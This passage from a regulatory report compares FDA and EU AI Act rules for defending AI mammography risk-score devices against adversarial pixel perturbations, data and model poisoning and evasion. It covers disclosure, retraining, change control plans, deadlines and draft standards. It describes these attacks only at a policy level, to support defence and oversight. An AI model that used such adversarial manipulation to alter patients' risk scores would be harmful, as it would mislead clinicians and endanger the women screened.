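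Politicians and regulators are still debating how much monitoring the FDA can demand. Some want the agency to have new legal powers to oversee AI devices after release, while others think its existing powers are adequate. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress told the FDA to assess whether it needs new ones.

#### Telling people about a weakness

A researcher might find a single pattern of faint pixel changes that raises most women's risk scores. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the manufacturer privately, the manufacturer investigates, and the two agree when to inform hospitals and the public. The FDA expects manufacturers to have a procedure for this and for handling weaknesses they find themselves.

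When a vulnerability in ordinary software is disclosed, a patch can be ready at the same time. Retraining and revalidating a model may take much longer. Hospitals need to know that the model's scores may be unreliable, but publishing the adversarial pattern would let attackers use it immediately. The manufacturer might therefore have to publish a warning and some protective measures before the model is fixed, and keep the pattern private.

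#### Why a model is harder to patch

Section 524B requires manufacturers to correct known unacceptable weaknesses on a regular cycle that they can justify, and to correct critical weaknesses that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible, outside that cycle. A risk is "uncontrolled" when the danger to patients remains unacceptable despite the protections in place.

A model's sensitivity to small pixel changes is a different kind of problem from an ordinary software fault, such as code for opening DICOM files that crashes when a header gives the wrong image size. A programmer can find the faulty lines, add a check, and confirm that the bad file no longer causes a crash. The fix should not change the scores for valid mammograms.

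| | Fault in file-reading code | Model sensitive to small changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A few identifiable lines | Patterns spread across the weights |
| Repair | Correct the lines | Retrain the model or add a defence |
| Effect on ordinary scores | None expected | Many scores may change |
| Test of the repair | The bad file no longer causes a crash | The old attack fails, but a new one may work |
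| Protection in the meantime | Block files with the fault | Restrict access, or stop using the score |

A small change in ordinary scores matters for Allix5. The fourth of the ten score groups in its clinical study had an average prediction of 1.68%, just below the 1.7% threshold. If retraining raised every score by just over 1% of its value, that average would reach the threshold, and some women would cross it with no change in their mammograms. Clairity would need to recheck calibration for the whole population and for each group of women before releasing the new version.

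A footnote to the FDA's 2026 guidance describes an update or patch that satisfies the law as one that "modifies device code to address a cyber risk". It is unclear from the footnote whether replacing a network's weights counts, because new weights leave the code that runs the network unchanged. Excluding them would be odd, since weights are in practice part of the product's software.

A more important gap concerns changes that the FDA considers unlikely to affect cybersecurity, such as algorithm changes that leave the architecture, software structure and connectivity unchanged. Retraining can fit that description, yet it can make a model much easier or harder to fool. For such changes, the FDA recommends a shorter set of documents, mainly about critical weaknesses and whether the manufacturer has corrected any since the last authorisation. A manufacturer could therefore submit a retrained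 model without a new adversarial test. The FDA says it will still consider known concerns, but a manufacturer that has not repeated the test may have none to report.

#### Retraining under a change control plan

The FDA's system is designed for devices that stay largely the same after authorisation, and a significant change may need a new application. In 2022, Congress created an exception that lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make and how it will assess them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA published its final guidance on such plans for AI devices in August 2025.

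Retraining a model to resist attacks could fit such a plan if the manufacturer set the conditions in advance. For a risk score, these might be:

- The AUC on a protected set of exams falls by no more than 0.01.
- Calibration stays within stated limits for every group of women.
- A fixed set of attacks moves fewer women across 1.7% than it did before.
- Testers design at least one new attack for the retrained model.

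These conditions are illustrative and do not come from the FDA. The last one matters because a model can learn to resist familiar attacks without becoming robust in general.

A change control plan works best for problems the manufacturer can foresee. If defending against a new attack required a different network or a detector in front of the model, the change would probably fall outside the plan, and the manufacturer might need to apply again. The FDA's order for Allix5 does not mention such a plan, so Clairity may have to consider whether any retraining requires a new application.

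Until the new version is ready, a hospital can use protections outside the device, which the FDA calls compensating controls. It could limit write access to the PACS, compare scores with those from protected copies of the images, or temporarily stop using the scores. Some clinics may install the update months after others, and their patients remain exposed until they do. The FDA therefore advises manufacturers to assess a weakness in every version still in use.

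## Requirements in the European Union and elsewhere

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, explicitly names adversarial examples, whereas Section 524B leaves them to interpretation. The Act sets duties for AI systems it classes as "high-risk", which include many medical devices. The duties for those devices don't start until 2 August 2028, and a proposal now before the European Parliament could change how they apply.

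### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The article separates accidents from attacks, much as the FDA does. Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, and paragraph 5 covers people who exploit a weakness to change the system's output.

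Paragraph 5 lists the problems specific to AI that a manufacturer has to address "where appropriate":

- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, which means tampering with pre-trained components, such as a public network that a developer adapts to mammograms;
- adversarial examples or model evasion, described as inputs designed to make the model err;
- attacks on confidentiality;
- flaws in the model.

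The manufacturer's measures must "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" these attacks, which takes more than making the model robust. Adversarial training helps with prevention, but a manufacturer would also need a way to detect attacks, a rule for withholding suspect scores, and a plan for repairing the model.

Paragraph 5 opens by requiring resilience against "unauthorised third parties", which clearly covers an intruder in a hospital's PACS. It less clearly covers a clinic that alters its own mammograms to raise their scores, because the clinic is an authorised user. The later sentence on adversarial examples is not limited to unauthorised third parties, so a cautious manufacturer would include the clinic in its threat model.

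Article 15 sets no minimum robust accuracy and no perturbation budget. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte and colleagues compare Article 15 with machine-learning research and find shortcomings in the article. They conclude that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions to performance, so the legal distinction between them doesn't match a clear technical one.

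### How a mammography device becomes high-risk

The AI Act doesn't list mammography software. It relies on the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III by increasing risk. The main official guidance on combining the two laws is a set of questions and answers, MDCG 2025-6, from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents the member states, and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board. As MDCG (2025) explains, AI is high-risk by this route if it meets two conditions:

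1. It is a medical device itself, or a safety component of one.
2. The MDR requires a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products, to assess it.

| Type of device | Notified body needed? | High-risk by this route? |
|---|---|---|
| Class I software | No | No |
| Class IIa, IIb or III | Yes | Yes |
| Made and used within one hospital under the MDR's in-house exemption | No | No |

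Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or above, so a program that marks suspected cancers would be high-risk. The manufacturer of a risk score could argue for class I by ruling out diagnostic and treatment uses, as the FDA's order for Allix5 does. That argument may well fail, because clinicians would use the score to decide who needs more imaging. If it succeeded, Article 15 would not apply.

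The in-house exemption leaves a larger gap. A mammography model that a hospital trains for itself may be as fragile as a commercial product, but it would not be high-risk by this route.

### What device law already requires

The MDR already applies, and it treats security as part of safety. Under its general requirements, manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security. They must also specify the IT security measures a hospital needs to run the software as intended, such as protection against unauthorised access.

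In its answer on cybersecurity, MDCG expects manufacturers to assess security risks from an early stage of design, protect data in transit and in storage, and detect and respond to incidents. They should also protect the training data and the trained model. MDCG names data and model poisoning but covers adversarial examples only under the general heading of AI-specific vulnerabilities.

MDCG acknowledges that the MDR does not explicitly address risks specific to AI. A notified body can already ask how a manufacturer handles altered mammograms, since a false score could harm a patient, but it has to rely on general duties, as an FDA reviewer does. From 2028 it could cite Article 15 of the AI Act. MDCG 2025-6 is not legally binding and was published in June 2025, before the EU changed the Act's timetable.

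Manufacturers can put the evidence for both laws in one technical file, and the MDR's assessment procedure and sampling rules apply. Before certifying class IIa devices, a notified body has to examine the technical file of at least one representative device in each category. For class IIb, the requirement is one in each generic device group. A company with several similar imaging products could therefore obtain a certificate before anyone outside the company had read the adversarial tests for all of them.

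### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

Duties for high-risk AI in medical devices were originally due to apply in August 2027. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them by a year, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after publication, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

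| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws |
| 2 August 2027 | Commission acts specifying where product law can replace parts of the AI Act |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI in products covered by Annex I, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

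*Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, also gives 2 August 2028 as the date for most AI-enabled medical devices. A device that also appears in Annex III still follows the assessment procedure in device law.

Many products will not have to comply even then. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model in the EU before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by the 2030 deadline whether or not their design has changed, which could matter for national screening programmes.

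The grace period could discourage improvements. If retraining a model to resist a new attack counts as a significant design change, the manufacturer would have to make the whole product comply with the AI Act. Leaving the model alone and telling hospitals to restrict access to their image archives might be cheaper. The MDR's safety duties would still apply, so the manufacturer couldn't ignore the weakness.

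### Will Article 15 still apply to devices in 2028?

Whether Article 15 of the AI Act applies directly to a product depends on which section of Annex I covers it. Medical devices fall under Section A, so their manufacturers must meet both the Act and the product law. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products under Section B, and the EU is supposed to write matching requirements into the laws for those products.

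The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A. Parliament had voted in March 2026 for a much wider move (summarised in IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*), but this was dropped in negotiations with the member states. The trade association MedTech Europe had lobbied for manufacturers to meet the AI requirements through device law alone, and it acknowledges in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that the result was not what it sought.

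The question is still open because the Commission is also revising the MDR. Its December 2025 proposal would move medical devices to Section B, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). Parliament's health committee has since backed a version that keeps most of the Commission's text (RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). In late November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that Parliament would vote in December, earlier than the Council of the EU (2026) had expected. Parliament and the member states would still have to agree on a final text.

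If medical devices move, whether manufacturers keep an explicit duty to address adversarial examples would depend on what the EU adds to device law. For machinery, the Omnibus requires the Commission to carry over the relevant AI requirements by 2 August 2028. A similar instruction for medical devices would preserve most of Article 15's effect. Without one, manufacturers would return to the MDR's general security duties.

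*Medizinprodukte*, a statement from TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, warns that the member states' position on the reform would mean fewer independent checks by notified bodies. Under the present rules, a device that no longer needed a notified body would also no longer count as high-risk through the medical-device route.

The Omnibus also contains a narrower exception that lets the Commission limit particular AI Act duties, including Article 15, where product law gives equal or better protection. The Commission would struggle to justify using this exception for adversarial examples while the MDR doesn't explicitly cover AI-specific risks.

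Under the Omnibus, high-risk products that meet the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of digital products, also count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Medical devices are outside that law, so their manufacturers have to show compliance with Article 15 some other way.

### The draft European standard

Manufacturers would usually show compliance by following a harmonised standard. Once the EU has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal, a manufacturer that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's standards organisations, wrote the relevant draft, prEN 18282, specifically to support paragraph 5 of Article 15. They published it in May 2026 as *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

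Its contents list closely follows the wording of the Act, with clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling adversarial attacks. The testing part covers the choice of relevant attacks, the design of the test and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, followed by a clause on acceptance criteria. Even this list is more specific than the FDA's advice on fuzz and penetration testing.

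DIN, the German standards body, promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a security measure is adequate (*Artificial intelligence* (2026)). Those criteria are unlikely to include a perturbation limit in grey levels for mammograms, because DIN describes the standard as not specific to any sector and the clause on acceptance criteria seems short, beginning on the same page as four other headings. A manufacturer would probably still have to justify its own pass mark.

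The public consultation on the draft, prEN 18282, closed on 15 July 2026. To speed up work on AI standards, CEN and CENELEC have allowed drafts to skip the final vote if the consultation goes well. They will address comments on those drafts only in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If prEN 18282 skips the vote, its first edition could keep weaknesses in the adversarial tests that reviewers have already pointed out.

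### The United Kingdom, Canada and international guidance

The draft may also have some influence in Britain, where the AI Act does not apply. The UK's standards body, BSI, is a member of CEN and issued the same text for comment under the title *BS EN 18282 Artificial intelligence — Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). British manufacturers could use it voluntarily to structure their tests, especially if they also sell in the EU.

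In 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, jointly published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One calls for good software engineering and security practices but gives no method for testing a model against altered inputs.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, in which national regulators coordinate their rules, was working on predetermined change control plans in mid-2025. MDCG expected that work to become the basis for EU guidance. A common approach would let a manufacturer plan a model's retraining once for several markets.

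### Selling in both the United States and the EU

A manufacturer that wants to sell the same mammography product in both markets needs much of the same evidence, but the legal position differs.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duty now | Reasonable assurance of cybersecurity under section 524B | Safety and IT security under the MDR |
| Adversarial examples named | In draft guidance | In Article 15, which applies to devices from 2 August 2028 |
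| Who reviews the evidence | The FDA, for each application | A notified body, which samples files in classes IIa and IIb |
| Main evidence | Threat model, risk assessment, security tests, list of software components and plan for updates | Technical file, risk management, security measures and, from 2028, measures against AI-specific attacks |
| Products already on sale | Section 524B applies when a new application is needed | Article 15 generally applies only after a significant design change |
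| Required robustness | No figure | No figure |

One well-designed adversarial test could serve both regulators, but the EU would also require the manufacturer to show how it detects and responds to attacks. The clinical thresholds of 1.7% and 3.0% may need to change for Europe because they come from US practice. If a European screening programme offers extra imaging at a different level of risk, the same shift in scores would affect a different group of women.

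The EU will require manufacturers to disclose more to hospitals. Under Article 13 of the AI Act, the instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the manufacturer has tested. A hospital could then ask which attacks the figures cover, a detail missing from Allix5's public summary in the US.

The US standard of "reasonable assurance" and the EU standard of an "appropriate level" don't define how robust a device must be. If an attack that changes each pixel by at most 4 grey levels moved 2% of women across a guideline threshold with one product and 20% with another, a reviewer could not tell from either standard whether either result was acceptable.

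The AI Act requires manufacturers to test against metrics and thresholds they defined beforehand. A company therefore can't choose its pass mark after seeing the results, but it can still choose a lenient one. Two notified bodies could reasonably disagree about the same product, at least until regulators or a standard for breast imaging set a limit.
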